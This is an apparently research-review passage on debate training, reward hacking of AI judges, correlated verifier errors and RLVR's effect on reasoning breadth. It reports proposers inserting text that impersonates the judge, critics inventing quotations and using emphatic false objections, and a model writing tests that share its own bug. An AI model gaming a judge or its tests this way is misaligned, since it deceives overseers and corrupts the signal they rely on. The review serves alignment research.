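Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported an early success for debate training in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model argued for different answers to a question about a short story, and the judge could see only the passages they quoted. Debate training made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, while training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not help. However, the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the experiment could not show whether debate teaches a model to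 give better answers.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested that directly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that solved about two thirds of the problems on its own. The debating model started out slightly less accurate than the judge but soon overtook it. The researchers used the known answers to the problems only to measure progress.

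In the main version, the proposer and critic each spoke once, after private reasoning hidden from both the opponent and the judge. The judge then voted eight times. The researchers compared debate with a baseline that had no critic, and with RLVR, which used the known answers instead of a judge.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
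| RLVR | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers. After the peak, the proposer's accuracy stayed near its highest level with a critic but fell without one, even as its reward kept rising. This difference is more important than the small gain of two percentage points, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

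The judge also stayed reliable for longer. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a judge that is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If the judge accepts TP correct answers and rejects FN, and accepts FP wrong answers and rejects TN, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

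If 70 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that accepts 66 of the correct answers and 9 of the wrong ones has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.68. If the proposer learns to fool the judge, so that it accepts 69 correct answers and 27 wrong ones, the MCC falls to 0.20. The proposer's average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.96, although its answers are no better. In the experiment, MCC fell steadily without a critic but held up much longer with one.

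In the baseline, the proposer learned crude tricks, such as inserting comments posing as the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. It also adopted an authoritative tone and declared problems flawed. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Debate largely prevented these tricks, though the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

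Slower training may explain part of debate's delay in judge exploitation. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep it stable, and used only half of each batch to train the proposer. A baseline with equally slow training would show how much of the delay the critic caused. Slower training is a less obvious explanation for debate's higher peak. The researchers put the probability that debate had the better peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same problem as independent.

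A side result helps explain why models learn to exploit the judge so easily. RLVR produced a large gap between rewards on training problems and new ones, while training against the judge produced a much smaller gap. Kenton and colleagues suggest that one trick can fool the judge on many problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to the problem.

### When the critic exploits the judge

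Kenton and colleagues obtained these results only after limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote much longer replies and won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long arguments. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that accuracy collapsed.

Even with the limit, the critic didn't become an honest reviewer. It pointed out real gaps in solutions, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold type and capital letters to insist that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw. It invented quotations when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning. Training led to much the same behaviour whether the critic was told to confirm correct solutions or to argue against them.

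Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that the critic's honesty mostly doesn't matter. Developers would keep only the proposer's first answer after training, so the critic can act like a zealous lawyer as long as the proposer learns to write solutions that withstand attack. This is reasonable if false objections fail more often than true ones. If the judge believes both equally, the critic no longer helps the proposer tell good answers from bad. The word limit may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error.

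Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in which the critic did exploit the judge. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was either Llama 3.1 8B or the same Qwen model. With the weaker Llama judge, the proposer's accuracy rose more than it did without a critic, though less than under RLVR. But the judge increasingly rejected correct answers, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree with the solution in the first and attack it in the second, when the proposer could no longer reply. The Qwen judge deteriorated in the same way but more gradually.

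Accuracy could rise while the judge got worse because training compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem. If the judge accepts a correct answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b, the direction of training depends on a − b. A judge with a = 0.2 and b = 0.05 rejects most correct answers but still accepts them more often than wrong ones. If a and b become equal, the proposer can learn nothing about correctness, and if b becomes larger than a, training makes the proposer less accurate.

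The two experiments differ in several ways that could account for the contrast:

| Feature | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Similar to a hard mathematics contest | Harder part of the MATH dataset |
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Room to improve at the start | Considerable | Little, unless reasoning is short |
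| Limit on the critic's reply | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or several hundred words |
| Final speaker | Critic, or proposer in the three-turn version | Critic |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems. They think the Qwen model had nearly mastered its dataset, which led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by restricting its reasoning. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few real errors to report, so it has more to gain from false objections.

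The length of the critic's reply looks at least as important, because the Gemini critic also came to dominate when it had no word limit. Speaking last can't explain the contrast by itself, since the critic also spoke last in the main Gemini experiment, but it probably makes exploitation easier. With the weakened Gemini judge, giving the proposer a rebuttal kept the judge more reliable and nearly restored the accuracy of two-turn debate under the normal judge. Neither experiment varied these features separately, and the results from Wells and colleagues come from a single random seed, so their relative importance remains uncertain.

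### Whether the critic has to learn

If debate works because the critic keeps adapting, an untrained critic should help less. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), at the research group Arcadia Alignment, tested this without training a model. For each question, they generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and had a judge score every pair. They then imitated training by choosing the solutions and critiques that scored best for their own side.

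The method, called best-of-n, draws n items at random with replacement and keeps the best. In a pool of N items ranked from worst to best, the chance of keeping the item with rank k is

(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n

A single draw from 50 solutions selects the top one 2% of the time, and ten draws raise that to about 18%. Increasing the number of draws, n, for the proposer or the critic therefore puts more pressure on that role alone.

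The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both debaters on 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Choosing solutions to get a high score from the judge lowered accuracy on some tasks, and adding an unoptimised critic counteracted this on programming and proofs. Optimising the critic as well made no measurable difference to overall accuracy. According to a follow-up comment, extra critiques helped mostly because averaging over them made the judge's score more stable. Choosing the most damaging critique added little, except in programming debates that included a rebuttal.

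The result seems to conflict with the Gemini experiment, where frozen critics did no better than no critic, or did worse. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic must learn alongside the proposer, but they describe the frozen-critic runs as preliminary. Best-of-n can also miss the benefit of a learning critic, because it selects from what the model already writes for each question and cannot reproduce a trick that spreads across thousands of problems during training. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limitation, and its confidence intervals do not rule out a small benefit. An untrained critic may be enough until the proposer learns to get past it.

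One of the study's examples also shows that a successful critique can reveal little about the judge. A program used the formula NM(NM + N − 1) for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point on a star-shaped tree with N arms of length M. A weak critique contained no counterexample, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique used the case of two arms of length one, where the formula gives 6, and gave 4 as the correct value, after which the judge's estimate fell to zero.

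The formula is wrong, so the judge reached the right verdict, but the critique the judge read contains a false calculation. The first step always reaches one of the two ends. Each further attempt to reach the other end takes two steps and succeeds half the time, so the walk needs four more steps on average, or five in total.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined when a judge benefits from a critic. They tested five pairs of debaters and judges without training them, and allowed the critic to agree with the proposer. Debate helped in three pairs, cutting the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge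 tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the finding fits the exploitation in the training experiments, since a judge that doesn't check claims does little to reward the critic for making true ones.

### Errors that models share

Even a diligent judge gets no help with an error that the critic overlooks. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which Kimi K3 misinterpreted a parameter for how a material hardens. It used the same misinterpretation in its program and in the expected results in its test, so the program could pass despite being wrong.

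Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, looked for this pattern across 37 models and nine benchmarks. They measured how much a model acting as verifier would improve results if the solver kept trying until the verifier accepted:

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − solver's accuracy

If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers a verifier accepts are right, the gain from verification is 15 percentage points. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, somewhat larger when they checked those of related models, and largest when they checked those of other model families. Verifiers accepted wrong answers more often when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's.

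*Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models checking answers to questions about medical images were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. Six models judged their own and one another's wrong answers without knowing which model had written each one. The difference remained after adjusting for each verifier's general leniency and for how convincing each model's errors were, either of which could lead a model to accept its own errors.

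None of these verifiers had been trained as critics. Rewarding a critic for finding faults may help it notice errors that it missed when writing the solution. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that a verifier with the same weights as the solver can still help by concentrating on one claim, looking up evidence or comparing several attempts that disagree. Shared weights make the critic more likely to miss an error, but they do not guarantee that it will.

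A critic from another model family would not be fully independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same company more often gave the same wrong answer, but so did more accurate models in general. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Similar training data could produce this overlap, but some of it may come from unexpected events that every model forecast poorly.

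The debate studies do not settle whether a critic from another model family would catch more errors. Elasky and colleagues always paired debaters with judges from the same family, and Kenton and colleagues used only Gemini models. Researchers could test this by collecting wrong answers that survived debate training and showing them to equally capable critics, one from the proposer's family and one from another. If only the outside critic could find the errors, they probably survived because of shared weaknesses.

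### Arguments that neither side can check

In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater can split a claim into many steps and hide the false one where finding it would take too much computation. An honest critic may then lose even if it knows the conclusion is false, because it can't find the mistake.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes a remedy in which a prover breaks a claim into smaller claims and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the claim whose estimate it thinks is most wrong, and the process repeats until the remaining claim is easy to check. The estimator can express doubt without locating the false step. In theory, honest play is the best strategy even when both sides have similar computing power, as long as the argument doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities.

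Guan and Hou tried to train small Llama models to play this game on reading questions. They trained the estimator on the squared difference between its probability and the true label, but it did not improve steadily, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover barely changed during training. Its average reward was mostly negative, and the smaller claims often had little to do with the original one. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters also failed to learn reliably.

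Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a fundamental mismatch between the theory's incentives and what a model can learn in training. Their experiment shows only that this training setup did not work, and leaves open whether the protocol would prevent obfuscation in a capable model. The main model had only 1 billion parameters, and its prover received at most 20 updates. The labels were noisy, and the debates were too short to contain the deeply hidden errors that the protocol is meant to expose. The abstract describes strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover hardly changed, so it can't have learned much exploitation.

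### Separating self-play from the fixed judge

Training a proposer against a judge without a critic resembles the attack on KataGo more than it resembles KataGo's self-play. Like the adversary in that attack, the proposer searches for whatever defeats a frozen model, in this case the judge. The judge accepts solutions that impersonate it, which looks like a blind spot because a person would be unlikely to fall for them. But the proposer found this weakness without an opponent, so self-play did not cause it.

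Such exploitation doesn't require training. Zhou, whose self-grading experiment came up earlier, also had a small Qwen3 model write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and kept the one its judge preferred for each problem. This selection widened the gap between the judge's approval rate and the true success rate from 20 to 59 percentage points, while the share of programs that passed their tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

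Zhou found a strong defence for questions with a single checkable answer. The judge accepted 72% of the wrong answers when it had to recompute the solution while looking at the proposed one, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first. The defence works only if the judge can solve the problem. A judge that accepts only answers matching its own can't be fooled more often than it is wrong itself, which is a strong guarantee for Zhou's judge because it solved 93% of the problems. The Gemini judge solved about two thirds, so under the same rule it could still accept up to a third of wrong answers, and perhaps more on problems the proposer finds hard.

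The critic exploits the judge because debate rewards it when the judge rejects an answer. This probably doesn't depend on the critic being a copy of the proposer. A separate critic with the same reward would have the same incentive to write long, aggressive objections, and the same judge could still accept them. Separate weights might reduce interference between the roles, as in safety training, but would not remove that incentive.

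Errors that both debaters overlook are the closest counterpart to the failure in Go, and the failure most likely to come from self-play itself. The evidence is indirect, because it comes mostly from models checking answers outside debate training. Replacing the critic with an unrelated model may not remove these errors. In Zhou's self-grading experiment, the errors that a Qwen model learned to make also became more convincing to judges it had never trained against. Llama's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 48% to 57%, and Gemma's from 76% to 92%.

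## Do pretraining and open-ended language protect against blind spots?

KataGo started from random play and learned Go almost entirely from its own games. A language model starts self-play only after pretraining on an enormous amount of human writing, so it may have already learned how to handle situations that its self-play never produces. Human writing also includes explanations of general rules, whereas KataGo had to learn from examples when a group of stones is safe. The pretraining data of current language models probably even includes articles about the cyclic attack.

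This is a good reason to expect fewer blind spots in language models, but only if pretraining covers the situation, later training preserves what the model learned, and the model can apply a rule that appeared in its training text.

### Go programs that started from human games

The closest test in Go would be to try the cyclic attack on a strong program that learned from human games before playing itself. No such test seems to have been published. The original AlphaGo started from human games, but DeepMind retired it in 2017, years before the attack was discovered. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are both vulnerable, but they learned from scratch. Tencent's FineArt is a possible exception. It dates from 2016, when the leading programs still started from human games, so the version that players beat with the attack may have learned partly from such games.

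Training on human games might not have helped much. Go players used KataGo heavily for years without noticing that it misjudged rings, which suggests that large rings are rare in human play too. People cope with them because they generalise correctly from a few examples, and a program that learned to copy their moves would not necessarily learn to generalise as they do. Testing a program trained on human games would still be worthwhile, because if it resisted the attack, that would strengthen the case that self-play causes the weakness.

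### What a model can solve in many tries

Even if pretraining covers a situation, later training could erase what the model learned about it. Researchers study this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers to a problem is correct. To estimate it, they collect n answers, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53.

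Pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose a model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 5% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and B never. Its average pass@1 rises from 17.5% to 45%, but its average pass@100 drops from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in models trained with RLVR. The trained models did better than their base models with one try per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. The table shows results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 821 competition problems it had not trained on.

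| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The last figure means that the model could solve about 43 fewer problems after training than before. In a separate comparison on the 30 problems of a 2024 contest, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

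How much a model narrows depends on how it is trained. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, and three produced models whose pass@256 matched or slightly exceeded the base model's. In other cases, lower randomness explains only part of the loss, because raising the sampling temperature until the trained model's answers were as varied as the base model's did not eliminate it.

Pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an answer only if the reasoning is also correct, and reports that RLVR then helps at every value of k. Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved in grade-school mathematics, and for five of six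 on the contest. These samples are small, but the same crossover also appears in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Guessing therefore probably accounts for some of the measured narrowing in mathematics, but not all of it.

All of this training used problems from existing collections, so none of it was self-play. It is still relevant because self-play on reasoning often uses the same algorithms. If ordinary RLVR already narrows a model, then the same degree of narrowing in a self-play system can't be attributed to self-play.

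### Why rare solutions disappear

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this kind of training does little for problems at the edge of a model's ability. GRPO scores each answer relative to others for the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem if all of its answers are wrong.

For example, if a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it will solve it at least once in 256 tries with probability 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%, so the problem counts as solvable. But training usually samples only a small group of answers. In a group of eight, all of them fail with probability 0.99^8, which is also about 92%. So training usually doesn't reinforce the rare solution, while it strengthens the model's common habits on other problems.

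This resembles poor coverage in Go, except that the language model has the solution to begin with and can lose it.

Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, Cai and colleagues found that ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by an average of only 0.5 percentage points. They then ran three rounds in which they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of the model's ability and trained it on a stronger teacher's solutions before returning to reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the base models. A small amount of outside material can evidently help a lot if it covers what the model cannot find by itself. But someone has to find those problems first, and they can only search problems already in the collection.

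Losing a solution that appeared once in 256 tries is also very different from having a blind spot. The Qwen model's single-try success rate nearly tripled, so almost anyone using it would have found it more capable. The pass@k results show that training can remove rare abilities, but they don't show that the lost problems have anything recognisable in common.

### Longer training and the newest comparisons

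The developers of ProRL, a recipe for unusually long training, reported in 2025 that it let models solve problems their base models could not. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested its successor, ProRL v2, along with 19 other released models that had learned from competition mathematics. All 20 had started from models that already wrote out long reasoning. Yang gave each trained model and its base eight tries at each problem and split the improvement in pass@1 into three parts:

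- **Finishing** is answering before the limit on the length of the response.
- **Reliability** is being right more often when the model does finish.
- **Reach** is solving problems that the base model got wrong in all eight tries, minus the base model's successes on problems that the trained model always got wrong.

Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. ProRL v2 trained for 3,000 steps, but its gain in physics at its own length limit came entirely from finishing answers. It reliably solved only three problems that its base model had always got wrong. However, reach leaves out problems where the base model ran out of space, and counting those as unsolved would raise the figure for ProRL v2 to 6.7 points. Long training may therefore extend what a model can do somewhat, but there is little sign that it does so by much.

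*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports similarly mixed results. After training, a small mathematics model correctly answered 29 grade-school problems that it had previously got wrong when giving its single most likely answer. The model had been able to solve all 29 before training when given 64 random tries. But in a run that seemed to have stopped improving, another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. That is a large gain for a user, even if the model could already have found the answers with enough tries.

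Yang's results also help show how much the models lost. Across 18 pairs of smaller models tested on 300 physics problems, there were 392 cases where the trained model solved a problem that its base model missed, and 457 where the base model solved one that the trained model missed. Most of these cases involved answers that hit the length limit, and many of the rest were due to chance. With 24 more tries, the trained models solved 23% of the problems that their base models had got wrong in all eight earlier tries, and the base models solved 27% of those that the trained models had got wrong. At this number of tries, there is little evidence that training erased much.

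Although physics made up at most about 1% of the training data for nearly all of these models, training on mathematics made their physics answers more reliable in all 16 cases where the base model usually had enough space to finish its answer. Some of the gain came from writing answers in a form that the automatic marker accepted, but the result is still good evidence that narrow training need not damage a neighbouring subject.

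### Self-play with varied problems

Self-play can also preserve breadth better than ordinary training does. *Beyond Pass@1* (Liang, Li et al., 2025) starts from existing problems with known answers. When the model solves a problem only some of the time, it uses one of its own correct solutions to write new problems that should have the same answer, then tries to solve them. This gives the model new problems to train on, while the verifier still relies on an answer from outside the model.

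When the model was rewarded for writing any solvable problem, it put hints or even the answer in the question. Liang and colleagues therefore rewarded only problems that the model solved some but not all of the time, a rule similar to those used for other challengers.

A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this method scored 18.3 and 22.8 points higher in pass@32 on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations (AIME) than the same model trained with ordinary RLVR. On MATH-500, the RLVR model did worse than the original model when both had many tries, while the self-play model stayed ahead of both at up to 1,024 tries. The self-play model did slightly worse than the RLVR model on two sets of Olympiad problems, but the overall results contradict the idea that self-play has to narrow a model.

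The same study contains one of the closest parallels in this literature to a blind spot. One of the training collections had only whole-number answers. Each self-made problem kept the answer of the original, so the self-made problems had only whole-number answers too. The table shows accuracy on a single try. The last column is for a version that also trained on 8,000 problems with other kinds of answer.

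| Benchmark | Original model | RLVR | Self-play | Self-play with added problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 33.3% | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 36.7% | 43.3% | 40.0% |
| MATH-500 | 82.6% | 87.0% | 75.6% | 88.6% |
| Olympiad-Bench | 49.2% | 54.8% | 45.9% | 59.9% |
| GaoKao 2023 | 73.2% | 78.7% | 62.9% | 79.2% |

The self-play model did extremely well on AIME, where all answers are whole numbers. The other three benchmarks include other kinds of answer, and on those benchmarks the model did worse than it had before training. It lost more than 10 points on GaoKao 2023, which draws on Chinese university entrance exams. RLVR on the same collection caused no such loss.

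Unlike most others, this comparison includes a control that started from the same model and the same problems. Self-play made the model much better on the problems its training covered but worse on easier problems outside it. Pretraining did not prevent this. In code repair, there was a similar decline on bugs written by humans.

The cause is less clear than it looks from the table. The self-play model practised on more problems, so it may have had more training on whole-number answers. Liang and colleagues extended RLVR to the same number of examples, but they report only competition scores for that comparison. They also found that the model did much worse on problems with other kinds of answer when they cut its training in writing problems to a fifth. Writing problems therefore seems to have limited the damage, which more likely came from solving so many problems with whole-number answers.

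The failure was also much milder than KataGo's. The model still answered most of the questions correctly, an ordinary benchmark revealed the problem, and a modest amount of outside data fixed it, whereas similar repairs to KataGo did not last.

### The size of the action space

Self-play did not cover everything that matters in Go, even though the board has only 361 points. Language offers far more choices. There are about 3 × 10^25 ways to place the first ten stones if nothing is captured, while a model that chooses each token, or piece of text, from a vocabulary of 50,000 can produce about 10^47 ten-token passages. Training therefore cannot cover language by trying every possibility.

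Even in Go, no system can train on every possible position. KataGo constantly encounters positions it has never seen, and it handles most of them very well because they resemble ones it has seen, with exceptions such as rings of stones. The number of possible moves is therefore a poor guide to either system's blind spots, which depend on how many different kinds of situation exist and how well learning about one kind carries over to another.

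Language models may be less prone to blind spots than Go engines, because practice on one phrasing should help with many others. "How do I get to the station?" and "Which way is the station?" share few words but mean nearly the same thing, and a pretrained model already treats them alike. In Go, adding one stone can change which groups live, so positions that look alike can need completely different moves.

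The same fact can also make self-generated training data look broader than it is, as with R-Zero's reworded questions. A million sentences might describe only a few hundred kinds of situation. If those are all the kinds that exist, coverage is easier, but if there are many thousands, most are missing, and we can't tell which is true from the number of sentences.

Yue and colleagues describe pretraining as both helping and limiting reinforcement learning in such a large space. A model that started with random text would practically never write a correct solution, so it would have nothing to learn from. Pretraining makes useful answers likely enough for reinforcement learning to work. But it also keeps the search close to what the model would have written anyway, since most departures from that produce nonsense and get no reward. In adversarial training, this would keep the attacks close to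 those the model already tends to write, a restriction that real attackers don't have.

The evidence on how far learning carries over is mixed. Absolute Zero practised only on programs and improved at mathematics, and Yang's models practised on mathematics and became more reliable in physics. In the whole-number experiment, however, learning did not carry over to a different type of answer, which a person would consider a minor change. Sha and colleagues found that fine-tuning can narrow a model's choice of game moves well before the model plays accurately.

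An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by teaching a model to resist one kind of attack, or solve one kind of problem, then introducing further kinds one at a time and counting how many examples the model needs to learn each one. If it needed fewer and fewer examples for later kinds, it would be generalizing through shared meaning. If it needed about as many for each as for the first, it would be learning each kind separately, as KataGo did with rings. The kinds would have to differ in more than wording, because new phrasings of the same request are the easiest case.

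### Easy questions that models still get wrong

Broad pretraining has not removed simple mistakes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions, in families of four close variants, and tested 18 models on them repeatedly. Most people can answer these questions, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. But on average, they got every try at every variant right in only 85.8% of the families, with individual models ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on a standard test and still be unreliable on an easy task.

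The mistakes also seem to cluster. If a model were right 97% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would get all four tries right on all four variants in a family with probability 0.97^16, or about 61%. The measured rate is much higher, so some families must account for a large share of the errors.

This still looks more like unreliability than a blind spot. When one success in four tries was enough, the top five models scored 100%. KataGo, by contrast, chose a losing move in all five positions where it had a billion visits. The benchmark also overstates how common such failures are, because each family began with a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong.

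*HumanSightBench* (2026), a benchmark of visual perception, found more systematic failures. Before an update added GPT-6 Astra, eight models each tried 2,876 items three times, and every model failed 461 of them (16%) on all three tries. That share was 62% for counting items and 37% for text recognition. Some of these items may be ambiguous or have incorrect reference answers, but that is unlikely to explain why so many involve counting. These failures come closer to the definition of a blind spot because many models share them and they fall into recognisable groups.

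Most of the remaining weaknesses seem to involve images. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. On SimpleBench, a set of trick questions in text, the claim that people outperform every model tested has been crossed out. While that claim still stood, Claude Fable scored 81.9%, compared with an average of 83.7% for the nine human participants. The pretraining argument roughly predicts this pattern if written material covers everyday situations better than images do. The pattern could also come from the way models process images, or from developers putting much more effort into training on text.

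### Defining a concept without being able to use it

The pretraining argument also assumes that a model can use the rules it has read. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Seven models had to define each concept, then recognise examples of it, produce one, and edit a passage so that it did or did not fit the concept.

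In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. A person who could explain the scheme would be very unlikely to make that mistake.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they did, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% of the time at editing one. The reported failure rate for recognising examples is 55%, scaled so that guessing counts as 100%. A guess between two options is wrong half the time, so the models were wrong on about 27.5% of these questions.

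Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an exam can test a person with a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will make the same error every time. If a model misunderstands concepts in ways that people do not, it can pass the exam and fail elsewhere. KataGo is an extreme case, because nobody watching it defeat professionals would have thought to check whether it could count the liberties of a ring of stones.

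The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so its failure rates are probably out of date. Its main point still limits the pretraining argument, because a model that has read an explanation of the cyclic attack might still fail to recognise a cyclic group on the board or respond to it correctly.

### Faults that were there before self-play

These brittle concepts don't show that language models have inherited KataGo's problem, because none of these studies compares a model before and after self-play. Language models made simple mistakes long before self-play training became common. Imitating text, limits on how they process images, and ordinary reinforcement learning can all produce such mistakes, so we can't tell from a finished model alone whether self-play caused them.

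Comparing commercial models does not solve this, because developers combine many kinds of training and publish few details. For example, OpenAI's recent models have trained on attacks from GPT-Red or its precursors. If they did better or worse than a competitor's models on easy questions, many other differences between the models could be responsible.

Of the models Mancoridis and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are easier to compare because they share the same pretrained model, though R1 had far more reinforcement learning on reasoning. The table shows how often each failed to apply a concept it had defined correctly, on the same scale as before.

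| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising examples | 57% | 47% |
| Producing an example | 38% | 39% |
| Editing an example | 36% | 52% |

R1 was better at one task, about the same at another and worse at the third. The standard errors are 5 to 9 percentage points, so only the difference in editing is clearly larger than the noise. If reinforcement learning generally made concepts more brittle, R1 should have been worse at all three. The comparison also isn't direct evidence about self-play, because R1 learned mostly from problems its developers supplied.

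KataGo has no pretrained version to compare it with. With language models, researchers can compare a self-play model with a matched control.

No published study appears to have trained an adversary against a self-play reasoner and a matched control. Liang and colleagues come closest, but they used fixed benchmarks instead of an adversary. Such a study would reward the adversary for problems that the control solved and the self-play model did not, with an outside verifier checking the answers, as in the test suggested for code repair.

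Yang's results show how easily such an experiment could mislead. In one check of 121 problems that only the trained model had solved in eight tries, the base model solved 87 when given 56 more tries. An adversary that searched thousands of problems would find many such apparent differences, so researchers would have to retest each one by sampling new answers. They would also have to run a second adversary that looked for problems the self-play model solves and the control does not. If both adversaries found failures that persisted on retesting equally easily, the two models would have different weaknesses. If the self-play model's failures were much easier to find and shared a simple pattern, that would be the first good evidence of an inherited blind spot in a reasoning model.
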